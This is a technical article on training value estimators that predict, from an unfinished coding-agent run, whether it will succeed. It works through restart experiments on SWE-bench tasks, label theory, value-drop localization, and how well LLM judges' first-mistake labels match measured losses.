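# Training value estimators on partial trajectories to locate failure in long agent runs

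## What a partial run is, and why one verdict per run is too little

A language-model agent works on a task in steps: it issues a command, reads the result and decides on the next command, often for dozens or hundreds of rounds. Developers usually grade such a run once, at the end, as a success or a failure. A value estimator is a second model, trained to predict from an unfinished run whether it will succeed. Developers can use the prediction to stop or restart a run that is likely to fail, and researchers hope to use it to locate failures. If the predicted chance of success drops from 60% to 10% after a step, researchers would suspect that step. Whether they are right depends on how the estimator got its training labels and on what it learned from them.

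### A coding run of 57 steps

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software issues from GitHub. The agent receives the text of an issue and a copy of the repository, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on 150 of these tasks, eight times each. Each step consisted of one action (a search, a file read, an edit, a test run) and one observation, which is whatever the computer returned. Runs were limited to 100 steps and took 61 on average, and about 8% reached the limit. In 68% of the runs, the agent's final changes passed the benchmark's own tests.

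One of the failed runs lasted 57 steps. The issue was about how Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, spaces subfigures. The agent confirmed the bug and, at step 5, read the subfigure class's code. At step 6 it started looking for a different class, which it assumed handled the spacing. It made its first edit at step 23 and got its first explicit failure signal at step 31.

Shen and colleagues rebuilt the agent's working environment as it was after step 5 and had the agent continue from there 32 times, each time with new random choices and only the steps it had left. Nine attempts succeeded. From the state after step 6, none of 32 did. The command at step 6 was a harmless file search, but the agent had changed its idea of where the bug was. The first failure signal appeared 25 steps later, when the run had long been lost or very nearly so (zero successes in 32 attempts are still consistent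 with a true success rate of up to about 9%).

Nobody could learn this from the verdict "failed". Nor does the verdict reveal whether another attempt would have worked. On this task it might well have, since the same agent solved it in at least two of its eight attempts. Other tasks in the set were different, as the distribution of results shows:

| Successes in eight attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
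|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 28 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 77 |

These counts imply 380 failed runs, of which 224 come from the 28 tasks that the agent never solved. Searching those runs for the fatal step is probably pointless, because the agent had little chance of success from the start. We can't be sure, because an agent with a true success rate of 10% on a task would still fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Another 16 failures come from tasks that the agent solved seven times out of eight, where the obvious remedy is to try again.

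*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction for models that reason through mathematics problems. A wrong answer may mean that the problem is too hard for the model, that another attempt would succeed, or that a single step ruined an attempt that could still have reached the right answer. Problems too hard for the model were the most common kind of failure in that paper's data too.

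### Terms and symbols

A *run*, or trajectory, is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task. If x is the task, a_t the action at step t and o_t the observation that follows it, then the *prefix* after step t is

h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, …, a_t, o_t).

The prefix h_t is the run cut off after step t, and h_0 is the task alone. A *checkpoint* is a step at which a researcher takes a prefix to label, train on or score. Few studies use every step. Shen and colleagues began with every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that, then added more where the results showed a need for them.

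The *policy*, π, is the agent as a source of behaviour: the model, its sampling settings, and the scaffold, which is the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and the output back. A model chooses its words partly at random, so one policy can take many paths from the same prefix, and some of them may succeed where others fail. The *outcome label* Y is 1 if the finished run succeeds and 0 if it fails. With B for the step budget, the *prefix value* is

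V(h_t) = Pr[Y = 1 | h_t, π, B − t],

the probability that this policy succeeds if it continues from this prefix with the remaining steps. Before the first step, V equals the policy's success rate on the task. After the last step it equals Y. The *risk* of a prefix is 1 − V. In safety work Y = 1 means that the run stayed safe, and the risk is then the probability of a violation.

A prefix value therefore depends on the policy and the budget as well as the transcript. A stronger model might recover a run that a weaker one could not, and a correct diagnosis at step 97 of 100 may add little value because too few steps remain to act on it. The value also depends on the grader. If a bad fix passes the tests, Y is still 1. Shen and colleagues graded 46 of the agent's patches a second time and got the same verdict on every one, which is evidence that the tests are consistent but not that every correct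 fix would pass them.

A *value estimator* takes a prefix, or part of it, and returns a number that should approximate V or the risk. Some estimators take the text as input. Others, called *probes*, take the internal activations of the model that produced it. Nobody can observe V directly, so researchers get training labels in three ways. A *copied label* is the outcome of the finished run, attached unchanged to each of its earlier prefixes. A *continuation* is a new completion of the run from the prefix, and the label is the share of several continuations that succeed. A *first-mistake label* is the step that a person or model reading the transcript marks as the earliest error.

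### Origins in game playing and mathematics

Copied labels are much older than language models. In reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward, a value function gives the outcome to expect from a state under the current policy. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, illustrated the standard way to learn such predictions with a forecaster who predicts each weekday whether it will rain on Saturday, then pairs each day's observations with Saturday's actual weather. He objected that luck corrupts the pairing. If a game passes through an unfamiliar position into one that loses 90% of the time, but happens to end in a win, the unfamiliar position is labelled as a winning one. He proposed moving each prediction towards the next prediction instead. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*,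 applied outcome labels to language models. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled them by the final answer alone, and trained a "verifier" to predict correctness after every token, or word fragment, which they likened to a value function. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared outcome labels with those of human annotators, who marked the first major mistake in each solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels on single steps and trained a process reward model, which scores each step rather than the answer. They used labels only up to the first error, so for a wrong solution the annotators added only the location of that error to the verdict. Math-Shepherd soon replaced the annotators with repeated continuations. Choudhury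 (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, applied the approach to agents, whose actions have uncertain effects on an outside environment and whose reward usually arrives only at the end. An agent's action is also seldom plainly right or wrong in the way a line of algebra is, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that its value has to come from eventual outcomes.

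### How researchers score an estimator

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

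To act on a prediction, a developer has to set a threshold and raise an alarm when the predicted risk exceeds it. *Recall* is the share of failing runs that set off an alarm. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of runs that set off an alarm but would have succeeded or stayed safe, out of all runs that would have done so. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on how often the agent fails. On the 1,200 runs above, 380 of which failed, an estimator with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would raise 304 correct alarms and 82 false ones, a precision of 79%. On 1,000 runs of an agent that fails only 2% of the time, it would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and its precision would drop to 14%, even though the AUROC could be the same in both cases.

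For rare failures, many studies therefore report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of runs that fail, so an area of 0.4 is poor if a third of the runs fail and very good if one in a hundred does.

An estimator is *calibrated* if its values match observed success rates, so that about 70% of the prefixes it values at 0.7 go on to succeed. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee, because an estimator that gives 0.68 for every run of the coding agent above is calibrated but can't distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. An estimator can also be calibrated on average but not for the cases of interest. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe whose predictions of correctness were well calibrated over all attempts. With a cutoff of 0.5, it still missed 81%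 of the larger model's attempts that a single step had ruined, and 47% of those where another attempt would have succeeded.

### Predicting the outcome, estimating the value, finding the step

Studies of value estimators take on three different tasks, which Subhnil and colleagues call detection, value estimation and localization. Success at one is easily mistaken for success at another. Detection means predicting how the run will end, and researchers can check it against the outcome label. Value estimation means estimating V accurately at a given prefix, which they can check only by sampling continuations. Localization means identifying the step where the run went wrong, which requires accurate estimates of how the value changes between neighbouring steps.

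A score can separate failed runs from successful ones well without showing where a run failed. Suppose we score each run of the coding agent by the share of successes among the other seven attempts at the same task, and keep that score fixed throughout the run. On the counts in the table above, this crude rule has an AUROC of about 0.95. It gives a reasonable estimate of value before the first step, but the estimate gets worse from there. The rule cannot locate a failure because the score never changes. In the Matplotlib run, for example, it is the same before and after step 6. A real estimator will not have seven other attempts to draw on, but it can get part of the same high AUROC just by judging the task's difficulty from the issue text, without using anything the agent does.

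Trained estimators also show this kind of gap, at least in mathematics. Subhnil and colleagues trained probes on activations from two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their detection probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both, though a classifier that used only surface features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences, already reached 0.77 to 0.78. For localization, they trained other probes on activations from the same layers and compared them with a rule that uses only the length of an attempt and always picks a late step. That is a sensible choice in this data because the median fatal step came 70 to 75% of the way through. On the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the fatal step did not beat this rule in any of ten training runs. An average over five such probes did beat it under one of two training settings, so the activations probably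 hold some information about the step. The researchers suspect that their reference labels are part of the problem. They placed each fatal step by sampling only 4 to 16 continuations at every second step, and labels that noisy may hide any skill the probes have.

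## Theory of what labelled partial runs teach an estimator

The Matplotlib run failed, so copying its outcome backwards labels the prefix after step 5 as 0, even though 9 of 32 continuations from that prefix succeeded. Many individual prefixes get wrong labels this way. An estimator can still learn the right values from copied labels because the errors average out over many runs.

### Why copied labels work

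Let z be whatever the estimator reads at a checkpoint and g(z) its prediction. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, which charges −log g(z) if the run succeeded and −log(1 − g(z)) if it failed. If a share q of the examples with input z come from successful runs, the average loss on them is

L = −q log g − (1 − q) log(1 − g).

The slope of the loss with respect to g is (g − q) / (g(1 − g)), which is negative when g is below q and positive when g is above it, so the loss is lowest at g = q. With unlimited data, q is E[Y | z], the success rate among all runs that produce this input. If 60 out of 100 such runs succeed, the best prediction is 0.6, even though every label is 0 or 1.

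Squared error has the same minimum. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) shows that the best score for a partial solution to a mathematics problem is the average label of all the sampled solutions that begin with it. Choudhury computed such averages directly. The agents played a text game, and repeated attempts at the same game often passed through the same history, so Choudhury could group the attempts by history and action and train on each group's average result.

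Prefixes of a coding run almost never recur word for word, so each one usually has a single label, which a large enough model could memorise. The averaging therefore has to happen across prefixes that the model treats as similar, and the derivation does not determine which prefixes those will be.

A copied label is the result of one continuation, the one the run took. Its expected value is V(h_t) and its variance is V(1 − V). Averaging K fresh continuations leaves the expected value unchanged and divides the variance by K. For a prefix with value 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a copied label and 0.09 for an average of 32 continuations. Both kinds of label therefore train an estimator towards the same target, but copied labels are noisier and require no extra continuations.

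### What the input has to contain

The best prediction is E[Y | z_t], whereas the value of the prefix is E[Y | h_t]. The two can differ if z_t leaves out part of h_t. Subhnil and colleagues state the relation in their Proposition 1. They assume that each run's outcome is copied to every step, that the estimator can be any function of its input, and that the loss is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability minimises its expected value. Cross-entropy and squared error both qualify. The best estimator is then

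g*(z_t) = E[Y | z_t] = E[V(h_t) | z_t].

The estimator learns the average value of all the prefixes that look the same in its input. Long runs count for more in this average because they supply more steps. The average equals V(h_t) only if the input keeps everything in the prefix that bears on the outcome, a condition that Subhnil and colleagues call representation sufficiency. They did not test whether their probes met this condition, and they concede that reading the activations of two layers at one token per step, as the probes do, can lose relevant information.

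An estimator can lose a lot of accuracy when it reads only part of the run. For example, an agent that has just searched for a file might be in one of two equally common situations. In one, it has understood the bug and the value is 0.8. In the other, it has misunderstood the bug and the value is 0. An estimator that reads only the latest command will give both situations a value of 0.4, however much training data it has.

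The training runs also determine which model's value the estimator learns. *Seer* (2026) trained a value estimator for research agents on runs by several language models. If one model would succeed 90% of the time from a given prefix and another 30%, and both are equally likely to have produced it, the best prediction is 60%, which is wrong for both. *Seer* also discarded runs that ended without an answer, so its labels leave out the risk of never answering, and it discounted the labels so that prefixes closer to completion score higher. The paper therefore treats the score as a ranking and does not claim that it is a calibrated chance of success for the deployed model.

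### How much supervision a long run adds

Cutting a run at twelve checkpoints yields twelve inputs but still only one outcome. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained on 61,315 excerpts from coding runs on 4,867 tasks, or about 12.6 excerpts per task. Survey statisticians have a formula for data that come in groups like this. If each group has m observations and any two of them have a correlation of r, the variance of the overall mean is larger than it would be for independent observations by the factor

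1 + (m − 1)r,

known as the design effect. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 11.6 × 0.5 = 6.8, and the 61,315 excerpts are worth about 9,000 independent examples. Cutting the runs more finely would hardly help. At 100 excerpts per run the figure would be about 9,600, and it can never exceed 1/r examples per run, which here is two.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) applies the same formula to repeated continuations from one starting point. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations provide about as much information as five independent ones. This cap does not apply to the restarts in the Matplotlib run. Each continuation there made its own random choices, so given the prefix, 32 of them count as 32 independent samples for estimating that prefix's value. They provide much less information about other prefixes.

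The right value of r depends on what the estimator is meant to learn. All excerpts from one run share a label, so r is 1 for estimating the agent's overall success rate, and the corpus counts as only 4,867 examples. The same is nearly true for any feature that stays fixed during a run, such as task difficulty. A feature that changes freely from step to step, such as whether the last command returned an error, has an r close to 0, so each excerpt counts as almost a full example for learning how that feature relates to the outcome. The figure of 9,000 is therefore only a rough estimate.

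More runs would add independent outcomes, but many would mostly teach the estimator which tasks are hard. In Shen and colleagues' 1,200 coding runs, differences between tasks account for about three quarters of the variance in outcomes, after allowing for chance in the eight attempts at each task. The remaining quarter includes luck that an estimator could not predict from any early prefix.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. Early prefixes of coding runs modestly improved the ranking of attempts at different tasks. But in an evaluation with 32,406 attempts, a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters was no better than guessing at ranking attempts at the same task, with a mean AUROC of 0.50 after 20,000 tokens. The model may have learned only task difficulty, or the attempts at a given task may still have had much the same value at that point, leaving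 nothing more to learn. The AUROC alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Distance from the end may weaken the signal further. Emadi models a run as a chain of states and assumes that every step shrinks the statistical difference between two possible earlier states to at most a fraction η of what it was. Consider an agent that is either on track or off track and has a 5% chance of switching at each step. Here η is (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. Twenty steps later, an agent that started on track is on track with a probability of 56%, and one that started off track with a probability of 44%. In general, if Δ² measures the difference between the states just after step t and H is the length of the run, then telling a good step t from a bad one takes at least on the order of

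1 / (η^(H − t) Δ²)

independent outcomes. Emadi calculates that with η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. On the same assumptions, 4,867 outcomes would reach back about 59 steps.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. Their theorem requires good coverage, which roughly means that the training runs visit the relevant situations often enough. Emadi attributes the difference between this result and the more pessimistic decay theorem to the coverage condition, because in the decay theorem's setting the coverage problem grows exponentially with the length of the run.

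The decay theorem is a limited obstacle to locating failures, because it applies to steps whose effects fade, and those steps cause only small value drops. In the Matplotlib run, judging from 32 continuations, the effect of step 6 did not fade. A step that lowers the chance of success from 50% to 10% changes the outcome distribution by 40 percentage points however far away the end is, and a few dozen runs through the same prefix would be enough to detect the change. But an ordinary training set contains only one run through that prefix, which makes the change hard to detect in practice.

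### From values to steps

The copied labels of a failed run are all 0, so they do not single out any step. The location has to come from changes in the estimated value. Shen and colleagues define the value drop at step t as

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t).

When the drops of a run are added up, every value except the first and the last cancels, and the sum is V(h_0) − Y. In a failed run Y is 0, so the drops add up to the chance of success that the agent had at the start. Dividing each drop by V(h_0) gives what the paper calls its *responsibility share*, and these shares sum to one. Here is an example with four steps:

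| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Drop | – | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Share of the loss | – | 8% | 8% | 67% | 17% |

Step 3 accounts for two thirds of the loss and is the decisive step. Shen and colleagues call a failure a *cliff* if a single step accounts for at least half of the sum of all positive drops, and *erosion* if none does. A share can be negative. If the values were 0.60, 0.30, 0.50, 0.10 and 0, step 2 would have a share of −33% because the agent partly recovered there, and steps 1, 3 and 4 would have shares of 50%, 67% and 17%.

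*AutoPSV* (2024) used this idea to label mathematical solutions without annotators. It trained a scorer on outcomes alone and placed the first error at the first step where the relative change in score crossed a threshold. The largest relative and absolute changes can occur at different steps. In the table above, step 3 removes 80% of the remaining value and step 4 removes all of it, so step 4 has the largest relative fall although the value drops by only 0.10. A 50% threshold would still place the first error at step 3.

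Shares that sum to one are no evidence that an estimator is right, because the differences in any series of numbers telescope, and even a bad estimator will produce such shares if its predictions end at 0. Taking differences between estimates also amplifies noise. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10, each drop has an error of about 0.14, and the largest random drop in a run of 60 steps will typically be around 0.3. That is enough to hide the small drops in the table and to be confused with the large one. Errors at neighbouring prefixes are often similar and partly cancel, but training does little to ensure this, because the loss scores each prediction separately.

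### Drops without a mistake

The chance of success at any point is the average of the chances that the agent may have one step later. For a fixed policy,

V(h_{t−1}) = E[V(h_t) | h_{t−1}],

which means that the expected change in value is always zero. In the example, the value before step 3 is 0.50. If half of the possible third steps lead to 0.10, the other half must lead to 0.90 on average. A drop therefore compares what happened with what usually happens to this agent from the same prefix.

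This standard understates habitual errors. An agent might misread an issue in nine attempts out of ten, never succeed when it does, and succeed 90% of the time when it reads the issue correctly. Its value at the start is then 0.09, so a misreading can lower the value by only 0.09. Some of the 28 tasks that Shen and colleagues' agent never solved may involve such errors.

A large drop may also be bad luck. Let Q(h_{t−1}, a_t) be the chance of success once the agent has chosen its action but before the computer responds. The drop then splits into two parts:

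Δ_t = [V(h_{t−1}) − Q(h_{t−1}, a_t)] + [Q(h_{t−1}, a_t) − V(h_t)].

The first bracket is the change in value due to the agent's choice, and the second is the change due to the environment's response. Suppose an agent with a value of 0.50 decides to download a package, which lowers its chance of success to 0.48, and the server then times out, which lowers it to 0.10. Only 0.02 of the 0.40 drop is due to the choice. In a deterministic environment the second bracket is zero, and Shen and colleagues point out that the drop is then the negative of the *advantage*, the reinforcement learning term for how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward model, which supports using changes in value as training labels for steps. But if the environment is unpredictable, a step label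 taken from a single observed drop would penalise the decision to download for the server's failure.

New information can lower an estimate even when the agent's chances of success haven't changed. An estimator might give a run a value of 0.8 because the issue text makes the task look easy, then lower it to 0.3 when the agent opens a file and finds badly tangled code. The code was tangled from the start, so if fresh attempts at the task succeed only 30% of the time, the true value was 0.3 all along. Restarting the agent from before and after the step would show no drop in its success rate.

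An estimator that reads only recent steps may also change its estimate at the wrong time. Liang and colleagues' monitor, for example, reads the last three steps and the step count. At step 6 of the Matplotlib run, an estimator with that window would have received only ordinary reading and searching, which successful runs contain too. Its estimate would probably not have dropped until the first explicit failure signal, 25 steps later, and only if such signals are more common in failing runs. That drop would be reasonable given the evidence but would miss the probable cause. Three steps later the signal would leave the window, and the estimate might rise again although the agent had not recovered. The rule that the expected change is zero does not rule this out, because it holds only when each input keeps everything in the previous one.

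A longer input lets the estimator place the drop earlier but doesn't guarantee that it will. The estimator would also have to detect at step 6 that the agent was searching for the wrong class, which may require diagnosing the bug better than the agent did.

### Quantities that depend on later steps

Some of the quantities used to locate a failure are about the future, and an estimator that runs alongside the agent has only the prefix. Subhnil and colleagues define the *best reachable value* of a failed run at step t as the highest value that the run has at that step or any later one:

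V*_t = max V(h_s) over all s ≥ t.

They place the fatal step at the first point where V*_t is 0.1 or less. Their Proposition 2 states that, among failed runs, a function of the prefix can return V*_t exactly if and only if

Var(V*_t | h_t) = 0,

that is, if the prefix already settles what the best reachable value will be. Better labels or a different loss cannot get around this, since they only change which function of the prefix the estimator learns. The fatal step has the same limitation: a prefix determines it only if every failed run that continues from that prefix has the same fatal step.

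Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.50, and the next step moves it with equal probability to 0.90 or 0.10, where it stays until the verdict. One in ten failed runs reaches 0.90 first, so its best reachable value is 0.90. The other nine have a best reachable value of 0.50, the starting value. For failed runs, the prediction at the prefix with the smallest expected squared error is 0.54, which matches neither value.

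The size of this problem depends on how much the later values vary, and an uncertain outcome alone does not create it. If the value stayed at 0.50 until the end, the best reachable value would be 0.50 in every failed run, so the prefix would determine it even though the run was equally likely to succeed or fail. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure how much the later values vary, and they state that the proposition does not explain why their probes did poorly at finding the fatal step.

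Which step is decisive also depends on what happens later in the run. After step 1 in the table, the largest drop so far is 0.05, and nothing in the prefix shows that a drop of 0.40 will follow. After step 3, the value is down to 0.10, so a later drop could exceed 0.40 only if the agent first recovered most of what it had lost.

The proposition does not prevent locating the fatal step in a finished run, because the later steps are available. Subhnil and colleagues show that the values along a finished run determine the fatal step exactly. It is the step after the last one with a value above 0.1. In the table, the fatal step is step 3.

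## Experiments that restart an agent from points in its own run

The restarts in the Matplotlib run were part of a larger experiment. Shen and colleagues used restarts to estimate values along 107 failed coding runs, 47 by the Qwen3.6-27B agent and 60 by a weaker one built on Qwen3.5-9B. They compared the estimates with the steps that language models marked as the first mistake, and calculated how much a restart at the right moment would have helped.

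### From a recorded run to a value curve

The study covers only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. For the main agent, this left 21 of the 150 tasks and 84 of the 380 failed runs. Shen and colleagues grouped these failed runs by length and by whether they had hit the 100-step limit, then sampled at most three runs per task. Of the 47 sampled runs, 18 (38%) had hit the limit, compared with 8% of all the agent's runs.

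To continue from step t, the agent needs the computer as it was after step t. The researchers started a fresh container, an isolated copy of the task's software environment, and re-executed the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared the output, changed files, return code and repository state with the record. They used 26 rules to mask details such as timestamps and memory addresses, which vary without affecting the work. If anything else differed, they dropped the run and drew a replacement from the same group. Of the 64 failed runs they selected, 47 (73%) matched the record after masking. Most of the others contained commands that print random tokens or list items in an arbitrary order, so the results may not hold for runs that rely heavily on such commands. Robot simulators are easier to restore. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, the simulator's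 state matched the record exactly in all 10,368 restarts.

Each continuation began with the messages that the agent had originally seen up to step t, with nothing added. An average run took 331 continuations, in five stages:

| Stage | Procedure | Continuations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 8 continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from the last step but one | 111 |
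| Bisection | Where neighbouring estimates differ by at least 0.25, test the midpoint and keep narrowing the interval, if possible to a single step (at most three intervals) | 35 |
| Confirmation | Raise both ends of the largest drop to 32 continuations | 72 |
| Point of no return | Raise candidate steps to 24 continuations | 58 |
| Label probes | 16 continuations before and after each step that a judge marked | 55 |

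Screening with eight continuations per estimate is crude. At values around 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.25, so chance alone will often trigger a bisection. With 32 continuations per estimate, the standard error falls to 0.125.

A run may still be recoverable even if a few attempts to continue it all fail, so Shen and colleagues certify a step as a point of no return only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its value is below 0.15. With 24 continuations, a step passes only if none succeed, because the bound is 0.10 with no successes and 0.19 with one. The researchers found a certified step in all 47 runs.

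The researchers fitted a curve that can only stay level or fall, and measured drops on that curve so that random falls in the raw estimates wouldn't count as losses. On 2,000 artificial curves with known shapes, the fit raised the share they classified correctly from 49% to 92%. But the fit also hides real recoveries. In two of the 47 runs, the raw estimates rose by too much to attribute to chance. In one of them, 2 of 8 continuations succeeded from step 60 and all 8 succeeded from step 70.

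### Cliffs and erosion

On the fitted curves, 17 of the main agent's 47 failures were cliffs, meaning that at least half of the total loss occurred at a single step. The other 30 were erosion.

One cliff came from a task on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The fitted value was 1.00 at the start, about 0.65 just before step 19, and zero after it, although the agent did not edit any code until step 22. A run on SymPy, an algebra library, eroded instead. Six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded. At step 7 the agent suspected that a particular function was introducing the error, and 20 of 32 continuations from there still succeeded. Its chances declined over the next 20 or so steps as it pursued this idea, and step 28 was the certified point of no return.

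The decisive step came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the first edit, so most runs took their largest loss while the agent was still investigating. Reads made up 81% of the decisive steps, only slightly more than their 75% share of all steps. The certified point of no return came a median of 2 steps after the decisive step for cliffs and 13 steps after it for erosion.

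The weaker agent's failures followed much the same pattern, with 20 cliffs, 40 cases of erosion and a median position of 27%. But this agent solved only 34% of its attempts and used all 100 steps in nearly half of them, so many of its values may have fallen because it was running out of steps.

The Matplotlib run has one of the steepest cliffs in the study. Step 6, where the agent turned to the wrong class, accounts for 95% of the loss on the fitted curve. Two control measurements complicate this account. The agent solved the task in two of its eight original attempts, but it failed in all 16 continuations from the start, which were run in two rounds of eight. When restarted after step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. The first five steps, in which the agent found and read the right class, may therefore have improved its chances, and step 6 may have returned it to roughly the position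 of an ordinary attempt. The fitted curve cannot show such a rise, and its starting value is 0.18.

In the other control, the researchers repeated the screening but gave the agent a full 100 steps from every point. The largest drop in the Matplotlib run moved from step 6 to step 41. Perhaps the agent can recover from its wrong idea if it has enough steps. The change could also be due to chance, since there were only eight continuations per point.

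### Shrinking budgets and uncertain steps

Shen and colleagues ran this budget control on ten runs of each agent. The full budget moved the decisive step later in four of the main agent's runs and earlier in none, and it moved the step later in all ten of the weaker agent's runs. Some late drops in value therefore occur because the agent has few steps left. In the main study, 31% of continuations ended because the agent ran out of steps. The share was 62% for continuations of runs that had originally hit the limit and 6% for the rest. The measured value suits a developer's decision about whether to restart an agent, because the developer faces the same shrinking budget, but it is less suited to finding reasoning errors.

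The exact position of the decisive step is also uncertain. Only 13 of the 47 runs had 32 or more continuations at both ends of the largest drop. In the others, the drop chosen for confirmation shrank when the researchers sampled more continuations, and an initially smaller, less well measured drop became the largest.

To test the whole procedure by simulation, they treated each fitted curve as the truth, drew random successes and failures from it, and applied the schedule again, 20 times per run. The schedule found the exact decisive step in 28% of these repeats and came within three steps in 47%. It did better on cliffs (39% exact) than on erosion (22%), where several drops are similar in size and random error often determines which looks largest. Without the confirmation stage, the schedule used 147 continuations instead of 276 (neither figure includes label probes), but it found the exact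 step in only 16% of repeats.

Shen and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should not score methods by whether they identify the exact step, and they regard the point of no return as more robust. But a point of no return certified by their procedure may not be final. The definition requires the value to stay low for the rest of the run, while the procedure looks for the earliest step with a low value and does not certify every later step. One run on Sphinx, a documentation tool, has a certified point of no return at step 76, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. The original run still failed, perhaps because the agent had a working fix by then but did not submit it in time. In four of the 47 runs, the decisive step comes after the supposed point of no return.

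### Judges' labels compared with measured values

Four OpenAI models served as judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3. Each read the full transcript and had to name the earliest step where the agent's thinking or action was wrong, given the evidence it had at the time, and contributed to a wrong outcome. The wording of this criterion came from Traverse, a collection of agent failures labeled with the first mistake in each. The judges gave 188 answers on the main agent's failed runs; 162 named a step and 26 reported no mistake.

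Only 7 of the 188 answers fell on the decisive step or within the short interval the researchers had narrowed it to. Another 67 came before it and 88 came after it, including 43 beyond the certified point of no return. Uncertainty in the measured step explains only part of this. A judge that always identified the true decisive step would match the measured one only about 28% of the time, but that would still be about 50 of the 188 answers.

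The label probes give a more direct comparison, since they do not depend on finding the largest drop. The researchers ran at least 16 continuations from before and after each of 95 distinct steps that the judges had marked. The success rate did not fall at 64 of these steps, fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at only 4. The result at any single step is weak evidence, because a real fall from 0.4 to 0.3 would be measured as no fall about a third of the time. But if most of the marked steps had greatly reduced the chance of success, far more than four would have shown a fall of 0.2 or more.

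In the Matplotlib run, three judges marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth, o3, marked step 49, a test run that passed. By step 17, only 1 of 16 continuations succeeded, so the success rate could not fall much further. None of the judges found any mistake in the scikit-learn run.

The judges also marked mistakes in runs that had succeeded. The researchers had included ten such runs, and the two GPT-6 models each flagged eight of them. GPT-5.5 flagged four and o3 flagged three, but they also reported no mistake in about a quarter of the failed runs. Both GPT-6 models flagged all ten of the weaker agent's successful runs.

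All four judges came from one company, and the two GPT-6 models gave the same answer on 52 of 57 transcripts, so their opinions are hardly independent. As a check, Claude Opus 5.5 and a human software engineer labelled 30 of the failed runs and the ten successful ones. Claude flagged none of the successful runs, and the engineer flagged one. Their labels on failed runs were no better at finding losses of value. Value did not drop at 9 of the 12 steps probed for Claude or at 5 of the 10 probed for the engineer. The samples are small and include only one human reader, but they suggest that the poor match between labels and losses of value is not peculiar to OpenAI's models.

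The GPT-6 judges did better than chance. For each step they marked, Shen and colleagues calculated the share of the run's total loss that lay within one step of it. That share averaged 16%, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step and 7% for the agent's first edit.

The results show that a first-mistake label is a poor guide to where this agent lost its chance of success. The judges may still have been right about what counts as a mistake, since an agent can make a real mistake and later correct it without harming the outcome. A mistake that it makes in nearly every attempt also hardly lowers the value. A judge might do better if prompted to estimate the agent's chance of success. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) has the model estimate the probability that the agent will finish within its remaining steps if it takes a given action and then continues as usual. The model also judges separately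 whether the action was useful, under instructions that later failure does not erase earlier progress.

### What a restart was worth

A low value is not enough to justify a restart, because a fresh attempt may have no better prospects. Let R(x, b) be the probability that a new attempt at task x succeeds within b steps. The restart rule that Shen and colleagues use is to restart after the first step t at which

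R(x, B − t) − V(h_t) ≥ 0.10.

They estimated R as the share of the eight original attempts at each task that succeeded within the remaining number of steps. In the scikit-learn run, R was still 0.75 after step 19 while V was zero, so the rule calls for a restart. A run on Django, a web framework, lost its chance of success only at step 50. None of the original attempts at that task succeeded in 50 steps or fewer, so a restart would have come too late. The rule gave a restart point in 30 of the 47 runs.

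The researchers first calculated the benefit from data they already had. For a random attempt at the study's tasks, the expected success rate was 0.44 without restarts, 0.57 with restarts at the restart point, and 0.53 with restarts at the certified point of no return. Restarting at the steps the judges had marked lowered the rate by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge.

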